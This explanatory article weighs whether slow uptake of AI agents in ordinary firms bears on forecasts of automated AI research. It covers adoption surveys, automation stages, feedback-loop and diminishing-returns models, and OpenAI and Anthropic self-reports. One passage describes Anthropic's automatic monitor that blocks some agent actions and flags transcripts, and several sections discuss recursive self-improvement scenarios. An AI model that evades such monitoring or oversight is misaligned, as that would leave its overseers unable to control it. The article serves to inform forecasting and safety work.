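# Whether broad adoption of AI agents matters for timelines driven by automated AI research

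## What counts as adoption, research automation and a timeline

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. The milestone that draws the most attention is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would compare with that of the industrial revolution. The most advanced models are trained by a few companies, called laboratories, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Many of the shortest timelines to transformative AI depend on a single mechanism, in which AI systems take over the work of developing better AI inside these laboratories. According to this argument, progress could then speed up sharply whether or not anybody else has found much use for the technology. Critics respond that AI agents have spread slowly through ordinary firms and households. Agents are language-model systems that pursue a goal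 over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a code editor. The critics suspect that whatever holds agents back in ordinary use will hold them back in research too.

Industry leaders had expected agents to arrive in ordinary work in 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post on 6 January that the first agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" (covered in NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?*). The writer Cal Newport recalls similar claims from the same months in *Why Didn't AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* OpenAI's chief product officer said ChatGPT would fill out paperwork and book hotel rooms, and the head of the software company Salesforce foresaw a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Programming agents did become very good, but general-purpose agents did not. Newport gives the example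 of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which spent fourteen minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a real-estate website. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that "Decade of the Agent" would be a more accurate label.

Forecasts of automated AI research have continued despite agents' failures at everyday tasks such as using a drop-down menu. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report on an expert workshop (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that such a system was "a few years away", according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). Whether agents' failures cast doubt on these forecasts depends on how closely the ability to automate research is tied to the ability to book a hotel room,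 and on what people mean by adoption.

### What the adoption figures count

The official figures on AI use by American firms come from the Census Bureau, which every two weeks asks part of a panel of about 1.2 million businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% did between December 2025 and early May 2026. The share has risen since. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's running compilation, lists 17.3% for the survey period ending on 16 November 2025, 21.8% for late July 2026 and 24.6% for early October, all from the same question. Following an executive order, the Bureau then reworded the question to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", and the next two surveys gave 24.2% and 25.0%.

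So uptake by this measure is low but has not stalled. It is also slightly higher than firms had planned. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reported an expected share of about 22% for autumn 2026.

Measured adoption depends heavily on the wording of the question, though. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of firms with 250 or more employees said yes in September of that year. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the responses after the Bureau changed the question to cover "any of its business functions". The figure for those large firms was around 30% by February 2026 and 40.7% by October. That later rise is a real trend because the question stayed the same, but much of the earlier jump from 12% to 30% probably came from the change in wording.

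Adoption figures also depend on how firms are weighted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts use at 18% of firms between November 2025 and January 2026, but at 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. Who is surveyed matters even more. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had gone through its own training programme, 86% used AI and 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports from a Census survey of June 2025 that 57% of American adults lived in a household where somebody had used AI in the past two months, but only 4.5% reported using it in place of hiring a person.

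None of these figures measures the use of agents. A firm whose owner once asked a chatbot to polish an advertisement and a firm that has handed its customer service to software both answer yes to the Census question. The American think tank EIG (2026) says that the share of tasks done with AI can vary dramatically among firms that all count as users, and that some workers use AI inside other software without knowing it.

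Forecasting timelines requires distinguishing chatbot use, agent use, and agent use that changes output. Chatbot use is the easiest to achieve, because a person reads each answer, throws away the bad ones and does the rest of the job. Agent use is harder because the agent sends the email or changes the code itself, so an early mistake can spoil the steps that follow, and the firm has to trust it with access to its accounts and files. Whether agent use changes output also depends on the rest of the firm. An agent that prepares invoices in a minute will not increase shipments if the warehouse is what limits them.

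*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring these separately. The survey, conducted for the consultancy McKinsey, drew 1,719 responses in May and June 2026 and defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. About 47% of respondents said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, and about 20% said the same of agents. Large companies account for nearly all of the recent growth. Among companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, the share scaling agents in at least one business function rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among smaller ones it stayed at 22%. The shares are much lower within any single function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists McKinsey's figures as 12% for IT, 10% for software engineering and 3% for manufacturing.

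As in 2025, about 37% of McKinsey's respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI. That figure covers all kinds of AI, so it doesn't measure how much agents contributed. In a more specific sign of changed behaviour, 32% said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. McKinsey's respondents are not typical of firms in general. Nearly nine in ten reported regular AI use in at least one function, compared with roughly a quarter of American businesses in the Census count.

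*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between use and effect in a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. People can therefore cite accurate figures and still disagree about whether AI has "been adopted". The critics' argument concerns agents that work unsupervised. Read cautiously, the surveys suggest that a minority of firms use such agents, that this share is growing quickly among the largest firms, and that the agents have had little measured effect on profits so far.

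### The stages of research automation

Like "adoption", "automated AI research" covers a wide range. Toner and colleagues divide a laboratory's work between research engineers, who write code, run experiments and fix what breaks, and research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. The division is rough because many people do both, but it helps distinguish four stages of automation.

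| Stage | What AI systems do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Write code, find bugs and grade outputs on request | Direct the work, check it and do much of it |
| Automated coder | All the programming on an AI project | Choose questions, design experiments, interpret results |
| Automated researcher | The whole job of a researcher, including the choice of questions | Set the organisation's aims and divide its resources |
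| No human involvement | The entire research process, including its direction | Nothing in the research itself |

As far as laboratories have disclosed, the field in late 2026 is well into the first stage but has not reached the third. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that several laboratories say most of their new code is AI-generated, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Generating most of the code also falls short of being an automated coder, because a person may still have to decide what the code should do, notice when it does something else, and write the parts the model repeatedly gets wrong.

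A timeline to one of these stages is a different forecast from a timeline to the next, and the gap between them could be short or very long. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose that programming takes up half the time of a research project and that AI makes programming instantaneous. The project then takes half as long as before, so research goes twice as fast, and no further improvement in programming can raise that figure. In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

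1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster, which can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*) however large *s* grows. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, and it is one of the models of research automation that Toner and colleagues set out. In another, which they call the expanding pie, each round of automation uncovers new kinds of work that only people can do. A third model runs the opposite way. Faster research helps to remove the remaining bottlenecks, *p* climbs towards one, and the later stages follow quickly on the earlier ones.

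A forecaster could therefore consistently expect automated coders within a year and automated researchers decades later. OpenAI's date of March 2028 is for the automated researcher. It implies little about how long it would take to get from there to research without people, and even less about transformative AI, which requires AI systems to do well outside the laboratory. Participants in the workshop disagreed about that last step. Some found it self-evident that a system able to do AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Others thought that the laboratories would first have to gather data on each new field, slowly and at great cost.

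Surveys of firms cannot show how far models have progressed through these stages, so forecasters rely mainly on two direct measures of ability. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time for a stricter figure. A model with a time horizon of one hour may need only minutes to finish a task that takes a person an hour. Chan and colleagues cite a time horizon of 1 hour and 10 minutes at the 80% rate for the most advanced model when they wrote, which newer models have since passed. Toner and colleagues think that high degrees of research automation would require AI systems to reliably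 complete tasks that take people several months. They also warn that existing tests contain very few "messy" tasks, in which the instructions are vague, success is hard to measure or other people are involved.

The other measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The research institute Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. The scores have no natural unit. They are useful for judging whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, but much less useful for working out what a model with a given score could do in an office or laboratory.

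### Uptake as evidence and uptake as a cause

Whether adoption "matters" for a timeline can mean two things, and people who argue about it often slide from one to the other.

Adoption is evidence about AI's abilities if we would expect its level to differ were AI more or less capable. Slow adoption of agents would then be a reason to think that they lack some ability, perhaps one that research requires. Toner and colleagues treat the delegation of work to AI outside the AI industry as a possible but indirect signal of progress in research automation. It would also be a late signal, since a system must have an ability before anyone can use it.

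Adoption matters as a cause if changing it would speed up or slow down AI progress even if today's models were no more or less capable. It would probably do this through money, because customers' payments can help buy computing power, and through data, because using a system produces a record of what works and what fails.

The claims about evidence and money need different replies. Saying that the laboratories need only their own agents, and can ignore everybody else's reluctance, may answer the claim about evidence. It doesn't answer the claim about money, because the laboratories still have to pay for the computers. Equally, proof that sales of agents fund research would not show that an agent unable to run a sales office is unable to run an experiment.

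When a price cut increases adoption, the increase is almost no evidence about what AI can do, but it can still affect timelines. About one in five of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs, including the charge for each unit of text a model processes, had constrained their use of AI. Suppose a laboratory halves its prices and these firms triple their use. The models are no more able than before, so a forecaster who sees the surge should not revise any estimate of AI's abilities. But the laboratory's revenue from these firms rises by half, and if that increase exceeds the added cost of serving them, the laboratory has more to spend on its next model.

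The agent's failure at the drop-down menu is the reverse case. Fees from people who wanted an agent to search for property were never going to determine how much computing power OpenAI could afford, so losing those users would have no measurable effect on the pace of research. The failure is still some evidence about research automation, because a system that cannot recover from a small obstacle in fourteen minutes might also get stuck halfway through an experiment. The strength of that evidence is open to dispute, and Toner and colleagues use trouble with a mouse and keyboard as an example of evidence that divides people. Those who expect slow progress see a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress blame the software that connects the model to the screen and predict that a better version will fix the problem.

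## The argument that progress inside laboratories is enough

The best-known supporters of the view that laboratories can speed up AI progress on their own have presented it through scenarios, economic models and probabilities, so any list of its premises is a reconstruction. This one keeps close to what they have in common:

1. Transformative AI will follow soon after AI systems automate AI research.
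2. To automate AI research, laboratories need only use agents in their own work.
3. Laboratories can build agents good enough for that without wide uptake by consumers and other firms.
4. Slow uptake is therefore a poor guide to when transformative AI will arrive.

Premise 1 links the date of transformative AI to the date of research automation, and premises 2 and 3 separate research automation from the use of agents outside laboratories. The argument needs premise 1 as much as the others, because if laboratories automated their research and transformative AI still took thirty years to arrive, how quickly hospitals and factories adopted agents could matter a great deal in the meantime.

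### Who makes the argument

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) told the story most fully in *AI 2027*. Their scenario follows a fictional laboratory called OpenBrain, which trains its models mainly to speed up AI research. In mid-2025 the agents sold to the public, advertised as personal assistants, "struggle to get widespread usage", while specialised coding and research agents are beginning to transform those professions out of public view. By early 2026 OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. In January 2027 a model called Agent-2 triples the pace of progress. OpenBrain keeps it in-house, partly because it is dangerous and partly because the company wants to focus on its own research, so the most capable AI system in the story has no customers.

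The forecasts behind the scenario also focus on progress inside AI companies. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when the leading company will "internally develop" a superhuman coder, meaning a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The company could reach this milestone without selling the system to anyone.

OpenBrain does sell its other models, though. In *AI 2027*, it has $35 billion in revenue and $40 billion in computing costs in 2026, and AI replaces some workers by the end of that year. Because the scenario describes a laboratory that sells products while its research agents are more advanced than those products, it supports premise 3 less than it first seems to.

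Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson defend premise 1 on its own in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask what would happen once AI systems could do every task in AI research, if the amount of computer hardware stayed constant. They don't give a date for when AI will reach that point. They point out that training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so a laboratory that had just trained an automated researcher could run a great many copies on the same chips. They expect the equivalent of millions of top researchers, unless the first such systems have to think for so long about each task that the chips can support only a few thousand. They think a runaway acceleration from better software is at least fairly likely if nobody steps in to prevent it, but they don't claim to be confident.

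In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a chance of 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement. He bases this on benchmarks and on what he sees in laboratories. On the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. In another test, Anthropic asks its models to speed up the training of a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, and a human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Progress is less complete on PostTrainBench, where agents try to improve small models that have had only basic training. The best agents scored 25% to 28%, while the versions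 trained by the laboratories' own researchers scored 51%.

A program can compute the score in all of these tests, which is not true of much research. Clark concludes that AI can now automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, and that nobody yet knows how much of the research it can automate. He thinks automating the engineering may be enough for AI to keep improving AI, because the field mostly advances when people scale up a working system, see what breaks and fix it. Without radical new ideas, progress would be slower but could continue. Ordinary firms' use of agents plays almost no part in his argument.

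### The core feedback loop

How soon transformative AI would follow the automation of AI research depends on how much AI progress speeds up further AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a core feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The paper measures algorithms by their efficiency. If a laboratory can train a model to the same standard with a third of the computing power it needed last year, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

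They measure the strength of the loop with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more researchers make 0.6% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.6. Elasticities multiply along a chain. If 1% more of A yields 2% more of B, and 1% more of B yields 0.4% more of C, then 1% more of A yields 0.8% more of C.

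A feedback loop is a chain that ends where it began. Suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient. AI becomes slightly more capable, this adds to research effort, and the extra effort improves the algorithms again. If the second improvement is larger than the first, the effect grows with every round, and if it is smaller, the effect dies away. Self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up with no growth in staff or computing power, therefore requires that

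return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

Over a period of steady progress, the return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiments. This ratio already includes diminishing returns. If effort has to grow by 10% a year to keep algorithms improving by 5% a year, the return is 0.5. The second term is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable. The third is the percentage by which AI capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

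This condition has no term for economic output, sales, customers or the number of firms that use agents, which makes it the closest thing to a mathematical form of the laboratory argument. Cunningham and colleagues also derive a longer condition in which output funds more computing power and data. If AI had no effect on output, the longer condition would reduce to the shorter one. They estimate the shorter one because it is simpler and because they expect the larger economic feedback loops to work more slowly.

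The condition also leaves a gap in premise 1. The loop needs only the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms, and these could accelerate without the broad capabilities that transformative AI requires.

### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate two of the three terms. They take algorithmic efficiency to have tripled each year and assume that research effort has too, since staff and chips have both grown at about that rate. The two growth rates are equal, so the return to research is 1. They use the ECI to estimate how capability responds to better algorithms. Multiplying a model's training computing power by about 2.7 is associated with a gain of roughly 6.5 ECI points, and they assume that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more computing power. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so each extra point is the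 same proportional gain and the elasticity is 6.5.

For the middle term, *e*, they have almost no evidence, so they work out how large it would have to be:

1 × *e* × 6.5 > 1, which means *e* > 0.15

On this scale, *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

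They then compare this threshold with a rough estimate of recent gains. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that comes to

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9% per point. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56 (0.59 if one first rounds up to 9%), well short of 1.

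The shortfall is easier to see over a single year. When algorithmic efficiency triples, the ECI rises by 6.5 × ln(3), or about 7 points. If each point raises research effort by 9%, those 7 points multiply it by about 1.9. But laboratories have had to triple their effort each year to keep algorithmic efficiency tripling, so extra staff and chips have to make up the difference. If staff and chips stopped growing, progress would slow.

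Several of these inputs could be wrong by enough to change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' self-reported fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only engineering, which is one part of research. The engineers were using Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points measure the gap to a different model. A METR survey that they cite found that technical workers reported smaller gains, of between 1.4 and 2 times. On the other hand, their figure for algorithms covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Ho (2026), which they also cite, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year when all stages are included. The table shows the loop strength for different combinations of these figures, with research effort still tripling each year.

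| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Uplift over 16 ECI points | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 times | 0.28 |
| 3 times | 4 times | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 2 times | 0.59 |
| 10 times | 4 times | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination passes the threshold, and it depends on an uplift that the economists doubt. The calculation supports little more than the conclusion that the threshold has probably not been passed yet.

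The loop also appears to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. An average over 16 points would not show a recent rise. If the first 8 points had added nothing and the last 8 had produced the whole fourfold uplift, each recent point would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold. But the computing power that runs coding agents is part of research effort. If effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithms are not keeping pace, the return to research has fallen.

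### Diminishing returns

AI researchers could multiply quickly and still make slower and slower progress if good ideas became harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model. In the model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the one before, and progress fizzles out.

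If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the second needs three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. Each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The intervals add up to eight months, when efficiency in the model becomes infinite. Physical limits would stop real software long before that point, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

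Progress accelerates if each doubling of software quality takes less than twice as much research as the last, and slows if it takes more. Eth and Davidson write the condition for acceleration as *r* > 1, where *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Their *r* corresponds to the return to research in Cunningham and colleagues' condition. The other two terms in that condition drop out under full automation, because when AI does all the research, making the software twice as good is equivalent to doubling the workforce. Eth and Davidson could therefore be right about what happens after full automation even if the loop is too weak today.

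The evidence on *r* is mixed. For computer vision, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson's best guess is 1 to 4, after adjusting for improvements that such figures miss, including new capabilities and better ways of using a trained model. They think two of these adjustments might each double *r*. The adjustments are judgment calls, and without them the estimate for computer vision, which they consider the most relevant, is compatible with a fizzle.

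Diminishing returns may also arrive early in the kinds of research that AI does best. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level code that carries out a model's calculations on a chip. If a kernel runs at 50% of the chip's possible efficiency, AI research can at most double its speed. Further gains must then come from other algorithms, such as the basic design of the model, where ideas take more resources to test. In this case AI would speed up progress only until the easily tested improvements ran out.

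### Experiments and computing power

All the estimates of *r* come from years in which researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments. If many of their discoveries depended on the added chips, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed supply would mostly be waiting for results. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson calls limited computing power "the strongest objection" to his own scenario. *AI 2027* assumes that it slows progress considerably. In March 2027 of that scenario, OpenBrain has a workforce equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would with people alone.

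Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) and Anson Ho and Whitfill (2025) examined how far researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite them for the point that the feedback loop could stall if research needs thinking and experiments in roughly fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu studied how laboratories responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

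Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Economists often assume that an input's share of spending equals its elasticity. If that holds here and the share stays constant, doubling the research workforce on a fixed supply of chips raises research effort by only 26%, because 2 to the power of one third is 1.26. The effective value of *r* also falls to a third, so the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision becomes about 0.47, and progress accelerates only if the original *r* is above 3. If experiments are harder to replace than this assumes, the gain in research effort and the effective *r* are even smaller.

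Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. They add that researchers can experiment on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers with time to spare could catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose more informative experiments and stop unpromising ones early. They could also concentrate on work that needs little computing power, such as improving the instructions and tools for existing models. Even so, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for *r* to between 0.5 and 2 when hardware is constant, a range too wide to settle the question.

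Their second worry is that training a new model takes months, however capable its designers are. They reply that laboratories can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. After a 30-fold improvement, for example, a laboratory could make its next training run three times shorter and still use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an acceleration but not prevent it.

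The reply about small experiments depends on whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scales than at small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the possible consequences with a deliberately extreme model in which a better algorithm helps only if the laboratory has enough computing power to use it. In that model, laboratories with a fixed supply of chips would make rapid discoveries for a while, but the capabilities of their models would level off until they acquired more chips.

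Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes both sides of the argument. Supporters of the scenario say that about half of AI's progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms, so making algorithmic progress ten times faster would make overall progress about five times faster even with no new chips. Sceptics reply that finding better algorithms takes experiments, which need chips. Only better measurements of how extra labour affects research when the supply of chips is fixed could settle this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and chips, though they acknowledge that this would be expensive.

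### What a weak loop does to timelines

If the loop is weak, timelines that depend on it become longer, whatever happens to adoption. For example, an earlier model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, put the median date for a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. The group's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, puts the corresponding date in 2032. Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automatic, and less came from new evidence about AI. The revision did not depend on how many firms were using agents.

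The same holds after full automation. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, the first doubling of software takes a month. Five doublings take about 73 days if *r* is 3, about 300 days if *r* is 0.7, and more than two and a half years if *r* is 0.5. Agents could be spreading through the economy quickly or slowly in any of these cases.

Even people who take the laboratory argument seriously are unsure about the "soon" in premise 1. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gives a 30% chance that AI will far surpass the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks within a year of an automated coder and a 60% chance that it will do so within three years, which leaves a 40% chance that it takes longer. Transformative AI may not require such capable systems, so it could arrive earlier.

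Fast progress does not prove that the loop is strong, either. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models AI development as a cycle and compares how much of each improvement returns as better research with how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements build on themselves if the ratio of the first to the second is above 1. In the simplest version of his model, more money, chips or researchers make progress faster without changing the ratio, so AI could advance rapidly for years without the loop ever becoming self-amplifying. He also finds that laboratories that each fall short of the threshold could pass it together by learning from one another's advances. This would not require anyone outside the laboratories to use agents.

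If loop strength is below 1, progress can still continue, but laboratories depend on more staff and chips every year. Premise 3 then becomes harder to defend, because somebody has to pay for the additional staff and chips.

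## How AI laboratories' use of agents differs from other firms'

Premise 2 of the laboratory argument is that laboratories can automate AI research by using agents in their own work, whatever other companies do. For that to hold, the obstacles that keep agents out of a bank or a hospital must be absent from a laboratory, or at least matter much less there. Firms can face at least five such obstacles: their software may be old and hard to connect to an agent, somebody has to answer for the agent's mistakes, staff may not know the tools, heavy use is expensive, and much of the work can't be checked automatically.

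### The obstacles one by one

AI laboratories have the least trouble with old systems. An insurer that wants an agent to settle claims may have to connect it to a thirty-year-old database, a supplier's website and scanned letters, whereas AI research already takes place in code. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, gives this as one reason to expect early automation. It assumes that AI research consists largely of optimising software, designing and testing experiments and building interfaces, and that much of this is software engineering. Agents can do such work by typing commands, so an agent that gets stuck on a drop-down menu could still be useful in a laboratory.

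OpenAI has some evidence that agents cope well with its internal systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that several teams held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical help. They might have asked for less help for other reasons, but we would expect this decline if agents were answering their questions.

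Laboratories can also let agents act more freely than other firms can. A bank that lets an agent move money must answer to customers and regulators when a payment goes wrong, whereas a laboratory whose agent ruins an experiment has mostly harmed itself. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Since Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that month, the monitor must have blocked over 20,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic checks, and people see about 50 of the most serious. Few ordinary firms could build these safeguards. But laboratories, like other firms, still risk an agent harming somebody outside, and OpenAI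 twice stopped some of its work in 2026 because of that risk.

Laboratory staff also know the tools better, since they build them and can use new models before anyone else. Zach Mink, writing in the newsletter The Rundown, sees this early access as a possible competitive advantage. The advantage may be temporary. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that set its developers a target of doubling their output with AI. The study counts pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, normally reviewed before they take effect. Developers' pull requests rose by about 12% when they began using AI, and doubled only after roughly nine months of use. Under the study's strictest controls, they rose to 1.5 times their earlier level. The target itself had little immediate effect. Lack of practice therefore seems to delay firms by months. Laboratories needed practice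 too, and at the start of 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was making only modest use of coding agents.

By mid-August that researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI calculated both figures at the prices it charges outside customers. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a person. Many firms would refuse to pay that, and about a fifth of McKinsey's respondents already said that operating costs constrained their use of AI. OpenAI itself pays only what it costs to run the chips, though it could otherwise use them to serve customers or run experiments. Cost therefore still constrains a laboratory, but less than it constrains other firms.

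Of the obstacles that other firms face in using agents, the one laboratories share most fully is work that can't be checked automatically. An agent trying to speed up a program can run it, time it and try again, but there is no such test for answering a customer's complaint or deciding whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug. Laboratories have an unusual amount of work that a program can score, which helps explain why their agents do so much of it. In OpenAI's records, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents wrote, even though agent use had grown in every category of research work since January.

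### What the laboratories report

Among AI laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most about their own use of agents, OpenAI in its September report and Anthropic in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and a later index of automation. All the figures below are self-reported.

| Laboratory | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | More than $600 a day | The median researcher's use of agents, at the prices customers pay |
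| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Total running time of agents in the research organisation, in units of eight hours |
| OpenAI, six months to July 2026 | Over half | Successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours in which a person stepped in at least once |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines of code added to the company's codebase that it can attribute to Claude, its AI model |
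| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | AI research and development work that Claude "leads" under human supervision |

The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how long agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours on a mistaken approach adds a full workday. It doesn't mean that OpenAI has gained the equivalent of three extra researchers for each one it employs. OpenAI also uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure. The figure does show how quickly use grew, because until June agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

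OpenAI says, based on its measurements, that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes. The share of tasks with interventions gives some indication of how much direction the system still needs. It doesn't show how much work people saved, because an intervention could be a brief hint or a rescue from complete failure.

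Anthropic's 80% figure is a share of code, not research. The company considers it conservative because some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools and its attribution system misses some of Claude's code. Its leaders have estimated 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The share was in the low single digits until Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came out in February 2025.

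The 26% comes closer to measuring research automation. It uses a 0-to-5 scale that first appeared in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), along with a list of more than sixty tasks that make up AI research. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, redirects it and approves the result. At level 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Over 90% of Anthropic's research and development work is at level 3 or above, and none of the work the company measured is at level 5.

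The share of work led by Claude grew more than 26-fold in six months, from less than 1% in February to 26%. That growth overstates how suddenly Claude improved, because if many tasks were just short of level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to level 4 at once. The boundary between levels is also imprecise, since Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic based its measurement on internal messages and documents, and it acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate work done by AI carries risks.

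### Whether research has become faster

People can use agents constantly and still misjudge how much they gain. In an early 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned whether 16 open-source developers could use AI on each of their programming tasks. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, because agents have improved so much since then and inexperience with AI caused part of it. But the gap of about 40 percentage points between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust people's reports of their own productivity.

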